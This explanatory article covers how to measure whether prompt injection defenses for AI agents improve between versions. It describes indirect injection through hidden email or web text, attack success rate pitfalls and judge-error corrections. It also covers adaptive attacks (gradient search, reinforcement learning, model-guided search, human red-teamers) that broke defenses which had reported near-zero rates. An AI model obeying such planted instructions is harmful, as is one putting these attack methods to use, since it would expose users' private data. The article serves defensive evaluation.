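# Measuring whether prompt injection defenses improve over time

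## Prompt injection, its defenses and the attack success rate

Prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that read material from outside sources. The attacker puts instructions into an email, a web page or a file so that the system will carry them out as though its user had given them. The usual targets are AI agents, programs built around a large language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Developers test how often such attacks succeed, and they cite falling success rates as evidence that their newer products are safer. In September 2026, Anthropic described its Claude Mythos 5.1 model as its most robust so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark. Whether a claim like that shows real progress depends on which attack was tested, which defenses were in place and how the testers counted a success.

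### How the attack works

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes how an agent works in a loop. The model receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It then writes a tool call, a structured command such as one to open an inbox, and ordinary software executes it. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the model writes its next call. The instructions, the request and the results are all in one stretch of text. Labels separate them, but nothing forces the model to treat a sentence from a stranger's email differently from a sentence its user typed.

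Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize some email, and one message contains hidden text telling the assistant to send recent internal communications to an outsider. Anthropic gives this example in its July 2026 system card (the test report accompanying a release) for Claude Opus 5. The hidden text can be as simple as white letters on a white background, which the model can read but the user cannot see. If the attack works, the user may get a good summary and never learn that the assistant also sent the communications.

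The harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the agent has access to. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) identified three conditions that together make data theft easy: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send information out. An email assistant meets all three by default. The attacker also doesn't need to pick a victim, since one passage planted on a public page can reach every agent that opens the page.

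Specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never talks to the agent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls it agent hijacking in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the prompt, like a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into an unauthorized discount. Jailbreaking also starts with the user, who tries to make the model drop its safety training and, for example, explain how to make something dangerous. The line between direct injection and jailbreaking is blurry, but indirect injection is clearly different from jailbreaking because the user is usually the victim, whereas a jailbreaker is a user who misuses the model.

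Willison coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He complains that many developers now think the term means jailbreaking and ignore prompt injection as someone else's problem. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) also treats the two as different problems with different threat models, or assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and controls and what resources the attacker has. Jailbreak success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent resists malicious instructions in an email.

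### Three families of defense

One family of defenses changes the model itself. In a late 2025 post on its browser extension, Anthropic explained that it shows its models injections inside simulated web pages during training and rewards them for recognizing and refusing the planted instructions. Other developers train models to separate instructions from data when the input labels each. This training makes models comply with injections less often, but it doesn't guarantee refusal, because the same model can respond differently to the same text on two occasions and an attacker can phrase a request in endless ways.

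A second group of defenses puts filters around the model. An input filter scans each email or web page and flags anything that resembles an injected instruction, and an output filter checks each action the model proposes before any software executes it. Anthropic offers both in some products. In its browser test of Claude Opus 5, with the model reasoning before it acted, 3.70% of attempts succeeded without the filters and none succeeded with both on. Willison is suspicious of filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks. He says 95% is a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt gets through.

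The remaining family of defenses restricts what the agent may do, so that it can do little harm even if an injection succeeds. Under a pattern called plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If asked to send today's schedule to the boss, for example, it commits to reading the calendar and then writing to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry could still corrupt the body of the message, but it could not change the recipient. Willison's "dual LLM" pattern splits the work between a model that can act but never sees untrusted text and a model that reads the text but cannot act. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, goes further by having its trusted model write a small program and tracking which data in that program came from untrusted sources.

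These restrictions can interfere with legitimate tasks, many of which require the agent to decide its next step from what it has just read, as when a coding agent follows a project's configuration file. Wang and colleagues tested eight defenses on a set of tasks that included this kind and found that none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some defenses that operated at the level of the agent's actions used up to three times as much computing as an undefended agent, and some refused so early that the agent became useless for complex work. An agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate can fall because the agent has become less capable.

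Because developers combine these measures, testers rarely examine a model alone. A defense version is one dated combination of model, filters and system restrictions, tested as a unit. Changing any part makes a new version, even if the product keeps its name. This matters when comparing results. In Anthropic's browser tests, the older Claude Sonnet 4 let through 2.0% of attacks with improved safeguards, while the newer Claude Opus 4.5 let through 7.6% with the old ones. Comparing them by model name alone would make the newer model look worse, although without safeguards it let through fewer attacks (8.0% against 13.8%).

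The attack success rate also depends on the model's settings. Claude Opus 4.8 can write out its reasoning before it acts, an option called extended thinking. In Anthropic's coding test, attacks on the bare model succeeded in 7.03% of attempts with thinking on and 17.44% with it off. In the browser test, the rate was higher with thinking on (31.5%) than with it off (17.8%). Opus 4.8 therefore has no single attack success rate to compare with a later model's.

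### Counting successes

Defenses are tested on scenarios. Each scenario consists of a user task, a place where the attacker can insert text, and an action the attacker wants. Each try at a scenario is an attempt, and a judge (a program, a model or a person) decides whether it succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. It does not show how the successes are spread across scenarios.

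If a test has 10 scenarios with 20 attempts at each, and 10 of the 200 attempts succeed, the ASR is 5% however the successes are distributed. All 10 could fall in one scenario, which gives the developer a specific hole to repair, or each scenario could have one, in which case no task in the test is safe from an attacker who keeps trying.

A third measure, success within k attempts (ASR@k), connects the two. It is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds. When k equals the full number of attempts, ASR@k is the share of scenarios broken. The table gives ASR@k for the toy test, averaged over every possible order of the attempts.

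| Attempts allowed per scenario (k) | ASR@k if one scenario holds all 10 successes | ASR@k if each scenario holds one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 20 | 10% | 100% |

The two agents have the same attack success rate when the attacker gets one attempt. With more attempts, the rate rises much more for the agent that is slightly vulnerable in all ten scenarios than for the agent that resists attacks reliably in nine, because retrying helps very little in those nine.

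Real results show the same gap. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an ASR of 0.5%, yet the participants broke 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%. A press release could accurately report either figure.

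The attack success rate (ASR) and the number of scenarios broken can move in opposite directions. Anthropic ran 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Mythos 5, with and without a filter on incoming text. With the filter, the ASR fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios broken rose from 8 to 11.

Researchers don't use consistent terminology. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, while Kurakin and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same problem in research on jailbreaking. One study had reported 89% for its own method, based on the best of 392 responses per request, and 31% for a rival, based on a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at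 least once in 392 tries, so the difference in the number of responses could explain most of the apparent advantage.

### Static, adaptive and transferred attacks

These rates also depend on the attacker. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks that someone wrote before examining the defense. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools, is a popular example. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but they become outdated. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the fixed attacks in early benchmarks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. An adaptive attack changes in response to how the tested defense behaves, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. Such attacks have broken defenses that looked nearly perfect on static tests. A transferred attack is developed against one system and then used against another.

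The success rate of transferred attacks depends heavily on which model they first broke. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition on every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who collects attacks from weak models will therefore underestimate how vulnerable a strong one is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly urges caution in comparing its own model's score with those of others, because the automated attacker in its injection test had trained against Claude models.

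### Four reasons for a falling rate

When a new version of a defense has a lower ASR than the old one, the defense may have improved. The attack may also have been weaker or out of date, the test may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance.

Anthropic's browser figures are fairly good evidence that a defense improved. The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 fell from 7.6% with the old safeguards to 1.4% with the improved ones. Both tests used the same model and the same kind of attacker, with 100 attempts per test environment, so the improved safeguards are the likely cause of the drop. But the attacker relied on techniques already known to work, so the figures are better evidence about familiar attacks than about new ones.

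An outdated attack can produce an equally impressive drop. In Anthropic's coding test, the ASR with thinking on fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. The attacks came from a Gray Swan tool called Shade, which had been optimized on an earlier set of models before it was used on the latest ones. Some of that twelvefold drop may have occurred only because attacks fitted to older models work poorly on a newer one. Results from Kurakin and colleagues make this more plausible. Recent Gemini models and some Claude versions had ASRs below 1% on attacks transferred from Gray Swan's competition, yet a stronger attacker still succeeded against models that had looked robust on such public benchmarks.

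Changing a test, even for good reasons, can make new results impossible to compare with old ones. Anthropic retired one benchmark in mid-2026 because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and it adopted another with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Scores on the two benchmarks cannot be compared. Smaller changes to the rules have the same effect. In Gray Swan's competition, most attacks counted only if the agent also hid what it had done from the user. The more robust models took the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of attempts, but many of those attempts failed the concealment rule. A tester who added such a rule between two versions would see the ASR fall even if the defense had not changed.

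Chance affects the ASR most when successful attacks are rare, as they now are against the best defenses. In a test of Opus 5 operating a computer through its screen, with thinking turned off, the ASR rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic switched its filter on. The rise came from one extra success in 2,800 attempts. Anthropic rightly called it indistinguishable from noise, and the same would be true of a fall of that size.

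These explanations can overlap. On the new benchmark, the chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Both models faced the same attacks in the same scenarios, so a changed test cannot explain the fall. But the attacks came from a competition held early in 2026, months before Opus 5 appeared, and they covered only 28 scenarios. The fall could therefore reflect outdated attacks or luck as well as a better defense.

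## Defining the quantity to compare between versions

An attack success rate (ASR) describes the result of one test, but developers who cite a falling ASR are claiming that the new version of a defense would hold up better against attackers in general. Chouldechova and colleagues, in a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, compare this to how doctors generalize from a clinical trial. If 65% of trial patients on a new drug survive three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment, doctors use those figures to estimate survival among everyone with the disease. The comparison would be invalid if one figure were for two-year survival and the other for three-year survival, and comparisons of ASRs often contain a similar mismatch.

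### The probability behind the rate

An ASR estimates a probability that the threat model defines. In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, a threat model has three parts: a criterion *s* for which outcomes count as success, a distribution *D* over the attacker's goals, and conditions *C* on the attacker's resources, information and methods. They wrote it for jailbreaking, where each goal is a harmful request. For prompt injection the natural unit is the scenario, so *D* sets which combinations of user task, insertion point and attacker's action the test represents, and how much weight each gets.

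The criterion *s* is the verdict of an imaginary judge who is never wrong, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Draw a scenario at random from *D* and let the attacker make *k* attempts under the conditions *C*. The probabilities of interest are then:

- One attempt: α(1) = P[s₁ = 1]
- Best of k attempts: α(k) = P[max(s₁, …, s_k) = 1]

The maximum is 1 if any attempt succeeds, so ASR@k estimates α(k). If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p* in a given scenario, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and α(k) is the average of this probability over all scenarios.

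Changing a model's settings can raise α(k) while α(1) stays about the same. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled two Llama 2 chat models 49 times per harmful request under each of 49 settings. About 20% of single responses counted as successes at all but the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

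The paper gives two conditions that are together enough to make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which rules out comparing α(1) for an old version with α(10) for a new one. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its probability. It fails if the scenarios don't represent *D*, or if the real judge disagrees with *s*.

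Test scenarios can treat harmless requests or actions as harmful. In one check of ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a well-known jailbreaking test, only one clearly broke the OpenAI policy the test was based on. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Prompt injection tests have the same problem. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) found that Agent Security Bench counted any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack, although several of those tools did nothing harmful.

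### What to hold fixed

Before testers compare two defense versions, they should settle every item in this table in writing and keep it the same for both.

| Item | A change that could lower the ASR by itself |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goals | The attacker must now get a payment sent, where opening a link used to be enough |
| Attacker's access | The attacker can no longer see how the agent responded |
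| Attack budget | The attacker gets fewer attempts or less computing power |
| Scenarios | In the new tasks, the agent seldom reads the planted text |
| Aggregation rule | Testers report successes per attempt instead of per scenario |
| Judge | The new judge applies a stricter rule or misses more successes |
| Model settings | The model reasons for longer, or the agent has fewer steps in which to act |
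| Safeguards outside the model | Filters are on in one test and off in the other |

Testers should keep conditions the same across versions, except for changes that are part of the new version. If the developer has added a filter, testers should run the new version with it and the old version without it, which measures the combined effect of the model and the filter. To measure the model's contribution alone, they also need to run both versions without the filter. They should fix the attacker's method, access and budget, but not the text of the attacks, because an adaptive attacker will write different attacks against each version.

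Details of the test software can affect the attack success rate (ASR) more than the defense does. Agent Security Bench used to add the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent hadn't chosen them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let an undefended GPT-4o choose its own tools, the ASR fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a different benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 attacks never reached the agent but still counted as attempts. The attacks failed to reach it because the software recognized only four descriptions of where to put them.

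*MetaPI* (2026), a method for turning ordinary agent benchmarks into prompt injection tests, reports two rates to account for undelivered attacks. One covers the full, fixed set of attacks, and the other excludes attacks that demonstrably never reached the place where the agent would read them. Both are useful because an agent that never opens the poisoned file may not have needed it or may have given up early. MetaPI also stores each result under a key computed from the attack, defense, models, system prompt and step limit. Changing any of these creates a new record, which makes it hard to compare mismatched tests by accident.

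### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss a real success or mark a failed attempt as a success. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly marks. If the true rate is α, then on average:

measured ASR = sensitivity × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On system A, the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16%, so the measured ASR is 46%. On system B, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured ASR is 60%. System A looks much safer only because the judge errs differently on the two systems.

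Similarly, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models in one published jailbreaking test. A judge based on fixed rules put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

When the attack success rate (ASR) is low, even a very good judge's false positives can make a relative improvement look much smaller than it is. If the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the true ASR falls from 0.5% to 0.2%, the measured ASR falls from about 1.47% to 1.19%. The true reduction is 60%, but the measured reduction is about 19%.

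| | True ASR | Measured ASR | Share of marked successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.5% | 1.47% | 32% |
| New version with a better defense | 0.2% | 1.19% | 16% |
| New version with no better defense, but a false-positive rate of 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.17% | 41% |

The true rate fell by 60%, but the measured rate fell by only 19%, because most of the "successes" are the judge's mistakes. The last row is more worrying, because the measured rate falls by about as much even though the defense has not improved at all. It falls because the judge wrongly counts slightly fewer attacks as successful against the new version. Perhaps the old model quoted planted instructions when it warned the user about them, and the judge mistook the quotation for obedience.

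### Correcting for the judge

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

estimated α = (measured ASR − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. For the old version above, the correction gives (1.47 − 1) ÷ (95 − 1), or 0.5%, which is correct.

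Testers can only estimate the judge's error rates, by having people label a sample of attempts. If people label 1,000 failed attempts and the judge has wrongly marked 10 of them as successes, the real false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected ASR for the old version could then be from zero to about 1%, a range that includes the new version's 0.2%. When the measured ASR is lower than the estimated false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number, which analysts usually report as zero.

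A measured rate of zero can also mislead, because an AI judge may have missed everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor transaction agents, points out that such a result puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some cases.

Correcting for the judge's errors is riskier when comparing two versions. Because labeling is expensive, testers may label only one model's outputs and reuse the judge's error rates for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction widened that gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction formula magnifies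 such a difference when the judge's sensitivity is not far above its false-positive rate. Labeling each model's outputs separately and using a different correction method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

A judge as good as the one in the table would barely magnify a mismatch, but at these rates a mismatch of 0.3 points is as big as the improvement testers are looking for. They therefore need labels from both versions, and the labels should come from attacks like the ones in the test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI judges of harmful output with 6,442 human-verified samples and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average in adversarial tests. Developers usually validate such judges on ordinary test sets, where the judges agree well with people.

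Prompt injection testers can often avoid the problem, because the attacker usually wants a specific action that ordinary software can check. But the check has to be precise. Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs under two rules. The ASR was 21.7% when an attack counted as a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, but 1.2% when the agent also had to use the attacker's details, such as the recipient's address. The looser rule had counted attacks as successful when agents used a tool, such as the database, that the user's own task required.

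When successes are rare, people can also read every attempt the judge marks as successful, which would be about 147 out of 10,000 for the old version in the table. This removes the false positives. Reading a random sample of the unmarked attempts gives a rough idea of how many successes the judge misses.

### Security has to come with usefulness

Even a perfectly measured ASR can mislead, since an agent that refuses every task scores zero. Eight of the 41 defenses that Wang and colleagues reviewed do something similar, abandoning the whole task when they detect an attack. Testers therefore need at least two more figures, the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking and the share it completes under attack.

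Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported all three measures for GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. With no defense, the agent completed 83% of tasks without attacks and 50% under attack, and 58% of attacks succeeded. An injection detector cut the attack success rate to 8%, but the agent then completed only 41% of tasks without attacks and 21% under attack. On another benchmark, a detector cut the attack success rate to zero, but the agent completed only 7% of its tasks, compared with 52% without the detector. A filter that rewrote incoming text to remove suspicious instructions did much better on AgentDojo. No attack in the standard test succeeded, and the agent still completed 74% of tasks without attacks and 69% under attack.

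The benchmark may partly explain that good result. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. Outside text in such benchmarks also rarely contains instructions that the agent should follow, such as a checkout page's request to log in, so a defense that ignores every outside instruction completes nearly as many tasks. *AgentDyn*'s 60 tasks all require the agent to replan and to follow helpful instructions from third parties. Almost all of the ten defenses tested on them either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work, and two filters reduced the share of completed tasks to nearly zero.

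An agent can also finish a task but leave something out without telling the user. Suppose a user wants a set of product reviews translated, and one review contains a planted instruction. The model can obey the instruction, translate it, or drop it. An ASR scores the last two the same, but only translating the instruction produces a complete translation. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,168 examples designed so that the three behaviors lead to different outputs. In one, the user wants a list of the universities in a document, and the planted question mentions a university that appears nowhere else. A model that obeys will answer the question, a model that treats it as data will add the university to the list, and a model that drops it will leave the university out.

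One study defined security as the share of examples in which the model did not obey the planted text, and fidelity as the share in which it did not drop that text. None of the 48 combinations of model, settings and defense did well on both. The undefended Llama 3.3 70B had 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security. With SecAlign, a defense that trains the model to prefer the user's instructions, security rose to 99.3% and fidelity fell to 71.0%.

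Defenses with nearly the same security also differed greatly in fidelity. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, SecAlign had 99.3% security and 73.9% fidelity. DefensiveTokens, which adds specially trained tokens to the input, had 98.1% security and 46.3% fidelity. The two would look nearly equal if compared only by ASR.

In 252 scenarios with tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 all had 100% security, but their fidelity ranged from 53% to 73%. Defenses don't explain all of that loss, since the undefended Llama 3.3 70B had only 44% fidelity in the same scenarios. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the security figures are little evidence of security against an adaptive attacker. *PISmith* (2026) used an adaptive attacker across 13 benchmarks with a small Qwen model and found no defense that stayed both useful and secure.

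A defense does not have to make a model less useful. Hermon and colleagues gave the SecAlign model further training that rewarded it for treating planted text as data. On document editing, which the training did not include, it did so in 81% of examples, up from 43%, and still obeyed the planted text less than 1% of the time. Restricting an agent's actions may also interfere little with ordinary work. The two-layer defense in *LivePI* (2026) blocked just 1 of 899 tool calls while an agent worked through 123 everyday tasks, though this count doesn't show how many tasks the agent finished.

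### Comparing versions at equal usefulness

Suppose an old version completes 90% of ordinary tasks and has an attack success rate (ASR) of 2%, while a new one completes 80% and has an ASR of 1%. If the new version has a filter with an adjustable threshold, testers can loosen it until that version also completes 90% of tasks, and then attack it again. An ASR of 1.5% at that setting would be progress. An ASR of 3% would mean the new version is worse, and that its ASR was lower before only because it completed fewer tasks.

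Shaw similarly recommends setting a limit on how much legitimate work an AI judge that reviews an agent's actions may block, then choosing the judge's threshold to fit. Default thresholds can be poor. In Shaw's test of a frontier model, adding such a judge raised the share of ordinary tasks that failed from 7.7% to 11.5% and did not stop the one attack out of 43 that had succeeded without it.

Some defenses, particularly those trained into the model, have no threshold to adjust. Testers can then look for versions that happen to be about equally useful. *SecPO* (2026) compares two ways of training the same Llama model. Scores on one usefulness measure stayed between 55.4% and 59.4%, so lost usefulness is unlikely to explain a large difference in ASR. Hermon and colleagues' results on reasoning also come close to such a comparison. Setting models to reason at length raised security by 12.6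 points on average and lowered fidelity by only 0.9. By contrast, moving from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised security from 69.3% to 85.2% but lowered fidelity from 77.3% to 67.7%, so it isn't obvious which model is better.

Whether a more secure but less useful version is an improvement depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the user. Hermon and colleagues consider a system that must either keep a suspicious passage or drop it. If a hijacking does harm *H* and losing a legitimate passage does harm *L*, the system should drop the passage when the probability that it is an attack exceeds L ÷ (L + H). For an agent that moves money, a hijacking might be 99 times as harmful as losing a legitimate passage, so the agent should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. A translation service might reasonably keep nearly everything. Developers can therefore call such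 a version an improvement for a particular use, but not for everyone.

A version that cannot do any of the tasks shouldn't be in the comparison. One small model in Shaw's study failed all ten trivial tool-use tasks, and Shaw classed its security as unmeasurable instead of crediting it with a low attack success rate.

### When a rough rate is good enough

Developers could reasonably object that they don't need any of this to find and fix faults. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that their argument doesn't cover every kind of attack testing. Such testing often aims for an "existence proof", an example of something going wrong that nobody had anticipated. One confirmed attack that makes an agent leak a password is enough to justify a repair, whatever the ASR. If the judge raises false alarms, a developer wastes some time reading transcripts. Rerunning a known attack after a repair is useful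 for the same reason, even though the result doesn't show whether other attacks would succeed.

A rough judge is also good enough to detect large differences. With the 95% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate used earlier, a true fall from 50% to 5% would appear as a fall from 48% to 5.7%. The two tests still need to use the same scenarios, budget and aggregation rule, because changing any of these could produce a fall that large.

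The strict conditions matter when someone uses the rates to rank products, approve a release because its ASR is below some limit, or claim that defenses improve between versions. They matter most for the best defenses, whose ASRs can be lower than the judge's false-positive rate.

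## Testing each version against an attacker who adapts to it

A fixed list of attacks favors the newer of two versions, because its developer may have trained it on that list or on similar attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker starts over against each version, repeatedly proposing text to plant, trying it on the defended agent, observing what happens, and revising the text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as the common structure of many successful attacks on language models, whether a program or a person carries them out.

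Early attempts against a good defense nearly all fail, so an attacker who knows only that they failed can't tell which one to improve. Attack programs therefore score how close each attempt came. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind, in tests of its Gemini models, measured how many edits would turn the agent's response into the tool call the attacker wanted. A response that called the right tool but left out the private data needed fewer edits than one that ignored the planted text, so the program kept working on the attempt that produced it.

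### Four kinds of attacker

Gradient-based search uses the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. It adds a string of tokens (words or word fragments) to the planted instruction, calculates which substitutions should make the action the attacker wants more likely, and keeps the best. The best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), originally took 500 steps of 512 queries each to produce a 20-token string. The finished string usually looks like gibberish.

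Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. The model proposes a text and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of text more likely. A search guided by a language model leaves the attacking model unchanged. A program stores earlier attempts with their scores and prompts the model with a selection of them to write a better attack. Human red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) also work by trial and error, but they can invent a new approach when the old ones stop working.

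The table lists the access each attacker needs and the cost of each attack. The costs come from Nasr and colleagues and from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026).

| Attacker | Access needed | Cost in a published test |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search | The model's weights | About 1.5 hours per run on one H200, a high-end AI chip |
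| Reinforcement learning | The agent's responses, and for some scores its word probabilities | 32 sessions of five attempts per test case, plus the training |
| Search guided by a language model | The agent's responses | Up to 800 attempts per scenario in one study, about 0.6 hours per run in the other |
| Human red-teamers | A screen that shows what the agent does | $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, with over 500 participants |

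### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented their study at USENIX Security in 2026. They ran adaptive attacks against 12 defenses, ten aimed mainly at prompt injection and two at jailbreaking. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

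The team chose the attack it thought most likely to work on each defense, so it did not run all four kinds on all 12. The next table covers the seven defenses that the team tested with several models on 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. The static test used one standard attack text. The search figures are the share of scenarios broken within 800 attempts, or ASR@800.

| Defense | Static test, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
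|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request after the outside text) | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 71% |

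On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no defense. A developer could have added any of these defenses to that model and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero.

Part of the gap between the static and search figures arises because the search could try 800 texts. But it rarely needed that many. In the scenarios it broke on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defense.

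PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defense. Spotlighting looks better on GPT-5 Mini, where it cut the share of broken scenarios from 75% to 47% and left the agent just as useful. Nasr and colleagues conclude that such prompting defenses add no robustness, which fits their Gemini results better than their GPT-5 Mini result. They expect a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, and they may be right, since the search ran only once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs.

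The other five defenses did no better. Meta SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injections, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, another defense that relies on training, and against Data Sentinel, a detector whose developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. It also reached an ASR of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, the two jailbreaking defenses. Gradient-based search reached 96% against RPO, the only defense on which the team tried it.

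Knowing how a defense works can help the attacker. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search reached an attack success rate of 76% against MELON when the attacking model had no information about the defense, and 95% when it was given information about how MELON worked.

Human participants did best of all. Of the 29 scenarios that both they and the search attacked, people as a group broke all 29 and the search broke 69%. This comparison favors the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, whereas the search had one run. The search was more competitive with individuals. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

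### Earlier results from Illinois and Google

Months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had broken eight defenses with gradient-based search, adapting the attack to each one. Against a filter, for example, they optimized the planted text so that the agent would obey it and the filter would also classify it as harmless. One filter had flagged 61% of the original attacks, but it flagged 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

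Under adaptive attack, every defense had an ASR above 50%. Training an agent built on Vicuna-7B to resist injections had cut its ASR from 56% to 12% on the original attacks, but the adaptive attack raised it above 56%. The study used two small models, gave the attacker their weights, and tested each defense alone. Its results show that these defenses were weak, but not how easily an outsider could break a commercial product.

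The study by Shi and colleagues at Google is more useful for comparing versions, because it tested two generations of the same model. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks produced by its own automated attackers, then ran 1,799 test prompts containing attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. The researchers then had three automated attackers develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5, to steal a user's passport number through an email or calendar tool. For each attacker, the table gives the share of unseen conversations in which its best text succeeded.

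| Attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a search guided by a language model | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic, in which a second model suggests improvements | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which adds random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

In the calendar scenario, testing with only Beam Search would suggest that Google had solved the problem, while testing with only TAP would show almost no progress. Google's training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why TAP's effectiveness fell more on email. The 18% result for the 1,799 prompts isn't directly comparable with these figures because those prompts involved other tools. Still, Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness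 without the adaptive tests.

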